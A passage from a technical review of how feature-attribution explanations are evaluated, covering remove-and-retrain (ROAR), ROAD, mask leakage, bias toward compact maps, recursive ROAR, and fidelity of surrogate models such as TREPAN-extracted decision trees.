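| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Hooker and colleagues report that the three common methods did worse than random choice on ROAR, for all three collections and at every level of removal. However, their own figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random when only 10% of the pixels are removed. Plain SmoothGrad generally did no better, despite needing 15 times as much computation. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than everything else. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

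In the second column of results, the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest is more useful than a random tenth, as it should be, but so is the tenth it ranks lowest. The pixels VarGrad ranks lowest are nearly useless, but on ImageNet those it ranks highest are less useful than a random selection. On the other two collections, VarGrad's top tenth is more useful than a random tenth but less useful than integrated gradients' top tenth.

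In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) suggest why useful pixels can end up at the bottom of the ranking. Integrated gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the most negative ones last, even though they may have strongly influenced the output. In one of their examples, removing the high-scoring pixels from a handwritten 7 leaves strokes that look like a 1, and a new network can learn that such strokes indicate a 7.

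Their experiments reproduced the original result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 63% after removing 90% of the pixels at random and 80% after removing the same share chosen by integrated gradients. Hooker and colleagues had found a hint of the same thing when they squared the scores, so that the ranking depended only on their size. Squaring lifted all three common methods slightly above random, but this doesn't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

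The two groups disagree about keep-and-retrain. Hooker and colleagues called it "a poor discriminator between estimators" because most methods scored within a narrow range, and they concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is an easier task. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR's range is wide partly because it mixes methods that keep the sign of a score with methods that discard it. In their tests, keep-and-retrain ranked integrated gradients first on all three datasets, while ROAR ranked it last of three methods on one dataset and first on another.

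They count integrated gradients' win in favour of keep-and-retrain, because integrated gradients ought to win in theory. This argument is weak because the test was meant to find out whether methods with good theoretical credentials work, so agreement with the theory cannot also validate the test. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients also led SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

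ROAR is still used. Sarpong and Commey call it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria in the literature", though they note that the computation it requires has confined it to small-scale use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half of the pixels chosen by its new method cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, a larger drop than any rival method produced. It infers that the method best identifies the features essential to "the model's decision-making process". But the 30% is the accuracy of a model retrained on the altered images, not of the model whose decisions the method was explaining.

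### Using a new model to test explanations of the old one

Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, either the original model had no use for those pixels, and the explanation deserves its bad score, or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of that information is removed, which is one reason for testing several levels of removal.

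They checked the reasoning on artificial data with 16 features, of which four are informative. Each row starts with a hidden random number z, and the label is whether z is positive. The features are

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, η is a random disturbance shared by all the features in a row, and ε is separate noise for each feature. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any trace of z.

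Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. ROAR, which retrains the model, correctly showed that the ranking was bad, because accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

The experiment supports less than it seems to. The 12 features contain no trace of z, but they do contain the shared disturbance η, and the best linear model gives them weight to subtract that disturbance from the other four. Blanking them therefore worsens the original model's predictions partly because the model relied on them. The retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 are dispensable, but an explanation that gave them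 a modest score would have been faithful to the original model. The true ranking is also the same for every row, so the experiment validates retraining after whole columns are removed but does not test ROAR's new feature, the use of a different mask for each instance.

Redundancy remains a problem despite this defence. As with the drop score, a faithful explanation can score poorly when the original model uses x₁ and ignores its duplicate. ROAR then removes x₁ early and the duplicate very late, and accuracy hardly changes in between. A random ranking will often remove both sooner and so appear better. Hooker and colleagues concede that this can happen with algorithms that ignore some inputs completely, such as very small decision trees. They advise blanking the ignored inputs before retraining, or recalculating the scores after every round. They did neither for their own networks, arguing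 that every input can contribute to a deep network's output.

Cai and colleagues are less sure of that, and list informative features that a trained model leaves unused among the causes of distorted scores. As a partial solution, they freeze the original network's inner layers and retrain only the last layer on the altered images, so the new model cannot easily switch to features that the original never learned to extract. This uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, and takes about 100 times less computation than full retraining.

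## What the retrained model's accuracy says about the explanations

ROAR treats low accuracy after retraining as a sign that the explanations identified the informative pixels. But the retrained model also receives the filled-in pixels, and their positions may be enough to predict the label.

### When the mask reveals the label

In a simple example, each image has two cells. One contains an object, written as 1, and the other is empty, written as 0. The label is the object's position, so every image is either (1, 0), labeled left, or (0, 1), labeled right. A correct explanation marks the cell that contains the object.

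Suppose ROAR removes that cell and fills it with 0. Both kinds of image become (0, 0), so the retrained model can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%, the best possible result for an explanation. Now suppose the fill value is 0.5, the average of all the cells and therefore the value given by ROAR's own rule. The images become (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The object is gone from both, but the 0.5 marks where it was, so the retrained model can learn the label from that. Its accuracy is 100%, the worst possible result, although the explanation is the same.

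| Cell removed | Accuracy, filled with 0 | Accuracy, filled with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The object (correct explanation) | 50% | 100% |
| Either cell at random | 75% | 100% |
| The empty cell (backwards explanation) | 100% | 100% |

Zero is the safer fill value here only because a 0 looks like an empty cell. If the empty cells were grey, with a value of 0.5, the two columns would swap.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a similar example and work out how far the mask can distort the result. They use mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The number of bits that the filled-in images provide about the label sets upper and lower limits on the accuracy of the best possible retrained model. Rong and colleagues split that number up as follows:

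outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the label, x′ the filled-in image and M the mask. The feature information is what the filled-in image adds about the label once the mask is known, which is what ROAR should measure. The mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The mitigator is what the mask adds about the label once the filled-in image is known, so it is large when the filled pixels blend in.

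In the two-cell example, the label carries 1 bit of information. The surviving cell is always empty, so the feature information is 0, and the mask provides the full bit. With a fill value of 0, the image is always (0, 0) and doesn't reveal the mask, so the mitigator is 1 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. With a fill value of 0.5, the image shows the mask, so the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

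Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by training a network to predict the label from the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, integrated gradients averaged with SmoothGrad, the network's accuracy was close to 80%, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, very small network could identify the pixels filled with the average colour almost without error, so the mitigator must be close to zero. These results show that a network can predict the label from the location of the blanks, but they don't show how much each retrained network relied on that information.

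A revealing mask doesn't mean that the explanation is bad, either. An explanation that traces the outline of a bird will leave a bird-shaped hole. The retrained model can recognise the bird from that hole, which counts against the explanation in ROAR. In keep-and-retrain, the reverse test, high accuracy counts in an explanation's favour, so a revealing mask can improve its score. When Rong and colleagues compared four versions of integrated gradients using the average colour as the fill, the SmoothGrad version, which had the revealing masks, came last on ROAR and first on the reverse test. Leakage could produce this pattern. It could also have contributed to the good results of integrated gradients on keep-and-retrain, the test that Cai and colleagues prefer.

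The same problem occurs with text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. If the explanations mark "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester masks it in the negative reviews. The word then remains only in positive reviews, so the retrained model can learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review. In one of their experiments, performance rose slightly as they masked more of the text.

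They trace the leak to a choice that researchers seldom document, which is that testers usually ask for an explanation of the *correct* label. A real user would not know that label, and using it makes the mask depend on the label from the start. Explaining the predicted label instead would make little difference with an accurate model, since the two labels are usually the same.

### ROAD and less conspicuous fill values

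To stop the leak, Rong and colleagues use noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, each one's value depends on the others, so the method solves the equations for all of them together. They also add a little random noise so that the network can't recognise the replaced pixels as exact averages.

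They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and compared the two rankings. They also compared the rankings with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Average colour as fill | Noisy linear imputation |
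|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining no longer changed the rankings much, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits it. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also goes back to querying the original model instead of a retrained one.

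The first row of the table counts against ROAR. With the usual fill, a method's rank in one removal order did not predict its rank in the other. The improvement to 0.61 is large, but agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because both could share a bias. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

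Cai and colleagues object to changing the fill at all. Many explanation methods define a feature's contribution relative to a particular blank input, such as a black image for integrated gradients. If the tester fills the gaps with something else, the test no longer measures contribution as the method defines it.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAD is also of little use outside images. Its interpolation works because adjacent pixels are alike (on CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89), and data such as a loan application has no adjacent pixels to interpolate from. Park and colleagues also describe another solution, Eval-X, which trains the evaluating model on images with a random half of the pixels masked. Because the masks are random, the model cannot learn to associate their shapes with labels.

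### Better scores from less information

Leakage makes good explanations score poorly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that an explanation's score can also improve while the explanation loses information about the model.

Their proof uses two random bits, X₁ and X₂, and a label equal to X₁. An explanation scores each bit, and a coin toss Z, which stands for whatever the model or the explanation method contributes, decides which bit scores higher. The scores are (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2. ROAR replaces the higher-scoring bit with 0. The retrained model is right half the time when that bit is X₁ and always right when it is X₂, so its accuracy averages 75%.

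We can calculate new scores from the old ones by giving X₁ the sum of the two old scores and X₂ that sum minus a small amount. The sum is 3 whichever way the coin lands, so the new explanation always ranks X₁ first and no longer depends on Z. ROAR therefore always removes X₁, and accuracy falls to 50%. The new explanation gets a perfect ROAR score even though it contains no information about the model.

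By the data processing inequality, no calculation that uses only the explanation can add information about the model. If such a calculation improves the ROAR score, the improvement must come from something else. In the example, it comes from the data, because X₁ determines the label. But suppose that Z = 2 because the model had mistakenly learned to rely on X₂. Then the old explanation was faithful, and its ROAR score was lower because of the model's mistake, which is the blame problem again.

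A made-up example proves only that this can happen. Song and colleagues looked for it in practice on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They removed pixels in two ways that do not depend on the model, either scattered at random or in one randomly placed rectangle, and retrained the model on each set of altered images.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
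|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

The rectangles count as an excellent explanation under ROAR because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When scattered pixels are removed, almost every missing pixel still has similar neighbours in the image, whereas removing a large rectangle can remove the whole bird. Any method that marks compact regions can therefore easily meet ROAR's usual minimum, which is to do better than randomly chosen pixels.

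Blurring an explanation should therefore improve its ROAR score, since blurring turns scattered dots into patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already found some evidence of this in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps too.

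Song and colleagues tested the idea in 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of map, three sets of images, and the removal of 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. They either blurred each map slightly or applied max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding three-by-three square. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of the 81 and max-pooling in 74. For ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76, so its less conspicuous fill did not remove the effect. Some of the differences were small, and the largest were on the bird photographs. Only Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, did not clearly benefit.

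They also measured how patchy the unprocessed masks were, using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each set of images and level of removal, this single number accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Some of the blurred maps may have scored better because they were better explanations. If an explanation is a mixture of correct scores and random noise, averaging each score with its neighbours can cancel some of the noise and make the ranking more accurate. The data processing inequality is consistent with this, because it limits how much information the map contains but not how accurately a simple ranking reflects it. The random rectangles contain no information to recover, so they are the stronger evidence that ROAR rewards shape regardless of whether the explanation is correct.

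A preference for compact shapes would also explain why, in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet tests, VarGrad beat random choice on ROAR but lost to it on keep-and-retrain. Removing a compact region destroys a lot of information, but keeping only a compact region preserves less than keeping the same number of pixels spread across the picture.

Park and colleagues add that ROAR can miss real differences between explanations. In their example, two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. One explanation correctly ranks the second pixel highest, and another ranks the first highest. A retrained model can separate the images as long as either pixel remains, so accuracy drops only after two removals for both explanations, and they get the same score.

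Their alternative, GOAR, shifts the whole image a little in the direction opposite to the explanation's scores, then uses an image generator to make the result look natural before retraining. It accounts for the size of the scores as well as their order. But the generator also changes the image in ways the tester does not control, as Cai and colleagues point out, so it is harder to tell what the test removed.

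### Testing a different model

Even with a perfect fill and no preference for shape, the accuracy would be that of a different model from the one being explained. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own retraining test, which they say evaluates the faithfulness of a method for a model *architecture* rather than for any specific trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

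An average over many trained copies may be enough for a researcher choosing an explanation method for a type of network, but a rejected applicant wants to know about the one model that rejected them.

The difference matters most when features duplicate each other, because the retrained model can switch to a copy that the original ignored. Madsen and colleagues developed recursive ROAR to deal with this. For text, it works as follows:

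1. Train a model and calculate an importance score for every word in every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of words in each text with a neutral marker, so that the length stays the same.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts.
4. Calculate new importance scores *from the new model*, mask the next 10%, and repeat.

In one example, a reviewer calls a film great and adds that they really liked it. A model may need only "great" to classify the review, so an explanation may give "liked" a low score. Ordinary ROAR masks "great" and then an unimportant word, so the retrained model can still use "liked" to classify the review. Recursive ROAR computes a new explanation after masking "great" and retraining. The retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explanation of it will give "liked" a high score, and that word will be masked next.

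Madsen and colleagues checked the method on the artificial problem with 16 features that Hooker and colleagues had used. When they used a linear model's weights as the explanation, recursive ROAR exactly matched the result of removing features in the correct order, but ordinary ROAR did not. They then tried both versions on eight text datasets. In one, the task is to detect diabetes from highly repetitive hospital records averaging about 2,200 words. On that dataset, gradient explanations beat random masking only with recursive ROAR.

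Madsen and colleagues summarise each result as the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the explanation, as a percentage of the largest area possible. A score of zero means the explanation is no better than random. The scores varied widely. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 57% for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and −14% for an older type of network. They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that no method is best everywhere. They add that integrated gradients is rarely worth the extra computation, since it takes about 50 times as much as plain gradients.

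But the −14% is hard to interpret, because integrated gradients may explain the older network badly, or leakage may have raised the retrained models' performance. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of leakage for this task and network in ordinary ROAR. They argue that recursion partly reduces leakage, because a word that has come to reveal the label should be among the next removed.

The number of tokens masked at each step also affects the result. RoBERTa received at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each hospital record. When Madsen and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose 10% of them, about 51 tokens, and masked them all at once, the model's performance fell to 65%. When they masked one token at a time and recalculated after each, it fell to 55% after only 10 tokens. Masking in bulk evidently wastes removals on words that duplicate each other. But masking one token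 at a time requires retraining the model for each token, which is practical only for the first few. Methods that are slow to calculate, such as SHAP, are impractical even with larger steps.

Recursion solves the problem of duplicates by using models further removed from the original. After the first round, every score comes from a model the tester trained for the test. If the original network ignored "liked", a method will still get credit for marking it later, in an explanation of another network. The final score therefore describes how a method performs over a chain of models, and only the first step uses explanations of the original one.

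Cai and colleagues instead stay close to the original network by retraining only its last layer. In their version of the test on ImageNet, integrated gradients beat random choice on ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from random on the Swin transformer, a newer type of network. Adding noise to the method's calculation restored its performance, which suggests that the problem lay in the method rather than the test. One of the two possible reasons they offer is that effects can cancel out. If the output is (x₁ − x₂)² and both features go from 0 to 1 together, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output.

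### One accuracy figure for thousands of explanations

ROAR produces one accuracy figure for each level of removal. Dembinsky and colleagues note that this figure measures how informative a method's selected features are on average, and does not directly assess the explanation of a specific instance. In the switch problem, where s decides whether x₁ or x₂ sets the outcome, a method that picks one of the two at random gives an accuracy of 75% after retraining. A method that is always right when s = 1 and always wrong when s = 0 gives the same accuracy, even though every applicant with s = 0 gets a false explanation.

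When the tester deletes a whole column, the remedy is to look at the change in error row by row. That works less well for ROAR, because the retrained model learns from the masks of all the images. In the two-cell example with a fill value of 0, a correctly explained image with the object on the left becomes (0, 0) once the object is removed. If all the other explanations are correct too, the images with the object on the right also become (0, 0), so the model has to guess and the explanation passes.

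Now suppose that the explanations of the right-hand images all wrongly mark the empty cell. Those images stay as (0, 1), so only left-hand images can be (0, 0). The retrained model therefore classifies our image correctly, and the explanation of our image appears to have missed the object. Neither our image nor its explanation has changed, so the result for our image depends on the explanations of *other* images.

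Rahnama's conclusion is therefore right about ROAR, which gives each row its own mask and so compares one collection of explanations with another. It is not right about deleting whole columns, which removes the same features from every row.

### ROAR and ROAD in 2026

Researchers still use both tests. Song and colleagues cite eleven papers that used ROAR to compare explanation methods, the latest from 2025, and say they aim to encourage caution rather than discourage its use. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting total variation next to the score. Their experiments cover only images, and they expect that the bias may take other forms in text or graphs. Sarpong and Commey, also writing in 2026, defend ROAR by pointing out that it explicitly controls for the shift in the data that removal causes, but this control doesn't address leakage, shape or the change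 of model.

Papers that propose new explanation methods have also begun to combine the tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which appeared at a major data-mining conference in 2026, uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 and adds ROAD on ImageNet because of leakage through the mask. Its method had the best overall ROAD score on all three networks tested. On ResNet-18, the gap between removing the least and the most important pixels first was 0.267, against 0.252 for the runner-up. The paper also checks how well the maps line up with the objects in the pictures, which involves no removal.

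The ROAD result addresses leakage, but not the effect of a map's shape on its score. The new method builds up the image from coarse structure to fine detail and is presented as producing a cleaner map with fewer isolated dots. The runner-up gradually removes a blur. ROAR and ROAD tend to give higher scores to the kinds of map these methods produce, whether or not those maps describe the model better. Blurring the rival methods' maps to the same degree and rerunning the tests would show how much of the lead remains.

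## Fidelity in rule extraction

The other established test for global explanations is fidelity, which measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's. Researchers developed the test in the 1990s for rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into rules or a decision tree that people can read.

When Craven and Shavlik wrote *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, neural networks were often more accurate than decision trees but much harder to understand. They gave two reasons for wanting a readable version of a network. Designers and users need to know how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it, and a network trained on scientific data may have learned a relationship that scientists have missed. Some earlier methods translated a network's internal units into rules one by one, so they worked only with certain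 kinds of network. Their method, TREPAN, only feeds inputs to the network and records its outputs, so it can be used with any classifier.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

1. Run the network on all the training examples, and replace their true labels with the network's outputs.
2. Start with a single node that contains every example, then repeatedly expand the node where there is most fidelity to gain. TREPAN scores each node as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A node that receives 40% of the inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% and matches on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.
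3. Choose a question that splits the node. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms have few examples left by the time they reach the lower nodes. TREPAN makes up the number to at least 1,000 by generating inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node and asking the network to label them.
4. Try to improve the question by combining conditions, as in "at least two of these three are true".
5. Stop splitting a node once the network's answers show, with high confidence, that nearly all inputs arriving there get the same label. Stop the whole tree at 15 internal nodes (the ones that ask questions), to keep it readable.
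6. Run the tree and the network on test examples that played no part in training, and count how often they agree.

TREPAN generates each input by drawing every feature separately from its distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, so it can produce impossible rows, as permutation importance does. The tree is therefore fitted partly to the network's behaviour on inputs that could never occur, but the final comparison uses only real inputs.

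Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds a decision tree directly from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
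|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's trees, although the difference from C4.5 on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer nodes than C4.5's trees, but node counts somewhat understate their size because one TREPAN node can contain several conditions. TREPAN's promoter tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), while its protein-coding tree had less than a quarter as many (36 against 155).

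### Agreement and the accuracy gap

In the table, fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Rahnama describes it as "the difference between the accuracy of global explanations and the black-box models", which is a different quantity.

Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels, and each is right on 80 of the same 100 cases. The gap between their accuracies is zero. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 cases. But if they make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 40 of them, 20 where only one classifier is wrong and 20 where only the other is. For any two-label task,

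disagreement = model's error rate + surrogate's error rate − 2 × (share of cases where both are wrong)

The disagreement can therefore never be smaller than the accuracy gap, but it can be much larger.

In TREPAN's results, the accuracy gap between the network and the tree was nearly the same on heart disease (2.7 points) and promoters (3.0 points), but the tree disagreed with the network on 5.9% of the heart cases and 14.3% of the promoter cases. By the formula, both were wrong in about 13.9% of heart cases, so the tree repeated roughly nine-tenths of the network's mistakes. On promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, but both were wrong in only about 3.8%. The tree correctly classified most of the promoters that the network got wrong, so anyone using it to find out why the network misclassified a promoter would get the wrong answer more often than not.

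Both meanings of fidelity are still in use. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, turn networks into logic programs and define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's. In the harder of their two tests, the network was 91.9% accurate and the extracted program 83.4%. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases.

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. They report both how often the rules agree with the judge and how far the two differ in accuracy, and they compare their method, GloVE, with an older one, GELPE. For the judge LlamaGuard on the BeaverTails dataset, GloVE's rules were two percentage points more accurate than the judge, yet gave a different verdict on 27% of the texts.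 GELPE's rules also differed from the judge on 27%, but were 24 points less accurate. Here the two methods are equally faithful if fidelity means agreement with the judge, but GloVE is much more faithful if it means a small gap in accuracy.

### When the network is wrong

Agreement with the network and accuracy on the task can also conflict. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the correct answer for an input x as h(x), the network's answer as f_N(x) and the rules' answer as f_R(x), and defines

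fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

When the network gets a case wrong, the rules cannot match both the network and the truth. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 cases. Rules that copy it perfectly are also right on 90, while rules that are always right match the network on only 90, so their fidelity is 90%. Rules that correct four of the network's mistakes and copy everything else have an accuracy of 94% and a fidelity of 96%, and raising either number further lowers the other.

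The usual checklist for extracted rules, which Andrews and colleagues published in 1995, included both fidelity and accuracy, along with consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou argues that researchers should drop either fidelity or accuracy, depending on their purpose. Someone who wants a readable model to replace the network should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. The second person should even be disappointed by rules that are more accurate than the network, since they don't show how it works. Zhou thought the main purpose of rule extraction was to produce accurate, readable models, but a lender explaining decisions its model has already made needs fidelity.

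Craven and Shavlik evaluate trees both as imitations of the network and as predictors. They set out to build a tree that classifies inputs as the network does, but TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 is in accuracy, which matters most to someone who plans to use the tree for predictions.

The same tension appears in *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves sets of rules to imitate networks trained on clinical data. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on data like the training data, but more accurate on data outside that range. *NeuroRule* suggests that the rules had learned the underlying principles of the data. This is useful to a hospital that wants to replace the network. But if the rules are, say, five percentage points more accurate than the network, they must disagree with it on at least 5% of cases, and they do not explain what the network did in those cases.

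### What an average hides

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still describe the model badly for a small group. If it matches the lender's model on 96% of 950 applicants but on only 80% of the other 50, its overall fidelity is 95.2%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They trained the black-box models on 50% of each dataset and the surrogates on another 30%, then used 10% for tuning and the remaining 10% to test both. They measured each gap by subtracting the fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity from the overall fidelity.

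The largest gap for a global surrogate was 13.5 points. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, and the groups were defined by race. The surrogate, a generalised additive model, adds up a separate curve for each feature. A small decision tree had a gap of 11.5 points on the same task. These cases were extreme, as no global surrogate had a gap of more than 1.5 points on the other three datasets, which had two groups each. The smallest group did not always fare worst. Giving every group equal weight in the surrogate's training data usually made little difference, though in one case it widened the gap considerably.

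Gaps like these can mislead anyone who uses the surrogate to check whether the model treats groups equally. If the surrogate approves five percentage points more of group A than the model does, and five points less of group B, it overstates A's advantage by ten points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups, where errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out.

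An average can hide errors on rare outputs in the same way. If a model rejects 3% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 97% but explains none of the rejections. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one remedy, calculating fidelity separately for each class. Gajcin and colleagues use another, the F1 score, which is low when the rules seldom reproduce one of the two verdicts. On BeaverTails, GloVE and GELPE agreed with LlamaGuard equally often, but their F1 scores were 0.70 and 0.16. For surrogates in general, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

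### Fidelity and size in recent surrogates

A surrogate has to be small enough to read, which usually limits its fidelity. In an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tree three questions deep agreed with a model made of many boosted trees on 92.1% of held-out cases. The paper notes that a deeper tree would agree more often but give more complicated explanations.

A better extraction method can sometimes achieve higher fidelity with fewer rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as a network of linked documents. On the standard dataset Cora, its 77 rules had a fidelity of 90.7%, while an earlier method produced 318 rules with a fidelity of 78.6%. On PubMed, another standard dataset, its 31 rules had a fidelity of 99.9%, compared with 69.7% for the earlier method's 153 rules.

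Language models can now write surrogates too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model studied clinical models only by querying them, as TREPAN does, and typically took 16 minutes per model. The language model's surrogates differed from the clinical models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates, and fitted 28 of the 32 models better. They were least faithful for neural networks, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

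For some models, fidelity does not need to be measured. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates guaranteed to give the same output as the model on every input in a stated domain. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or set of boosted trees can be converted into a single equivalent tree of the smallest possible size. This tree has perfect fidelity on any test sample, but it may still be far too large to read.

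Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, as Rudin's example of race and re-arrest suggests. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes "external fidelity", which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns the decision process. Testers can estimate internal fidelity by comparing how the two models rank the features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. It finds that two models can make matching predictions while giving weight to different parts of the input.

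### One surrogate and one held-out sample

Rahnama objects to using fidelity for local explanations because the surrogate and the black-box model learn from different data and labels. The same is true of TREPAN, whose tree learns from real and generated inputs labelled by the network, while the network itself learns from real examples with their true labels. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, the surrogates and the black-box models shared no training rows. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) say in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that a global surrogate may or may not be trained on the same inputs as the original model.

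So different training data does not by itself rule out fidelity. The tree is a surrogate because it is trained on the network's labels, whereas a tree trained on the true labels, like C4.5's, is an alternative to the network rather than an imitation of it.

The objection is stronger if fidelity means the difference between the two models' accuracies. Nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid the loan, so neither model's accuracy on invented applicants can be calculated, and neither can the difference. Agreement between the models can still be measured, because it only requires an output from each model for the same input, however they were trained.

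Global extraction has one surrogate and one set of held-out inputs on which to judge it. Every input counts towards the same score, and a tester can run competing surrogates on the same inputs. Holding the inputs back matters because a surrogate scored on its own training inputs, as in the version Bodria and colleagues describe, could do well by memorising them.

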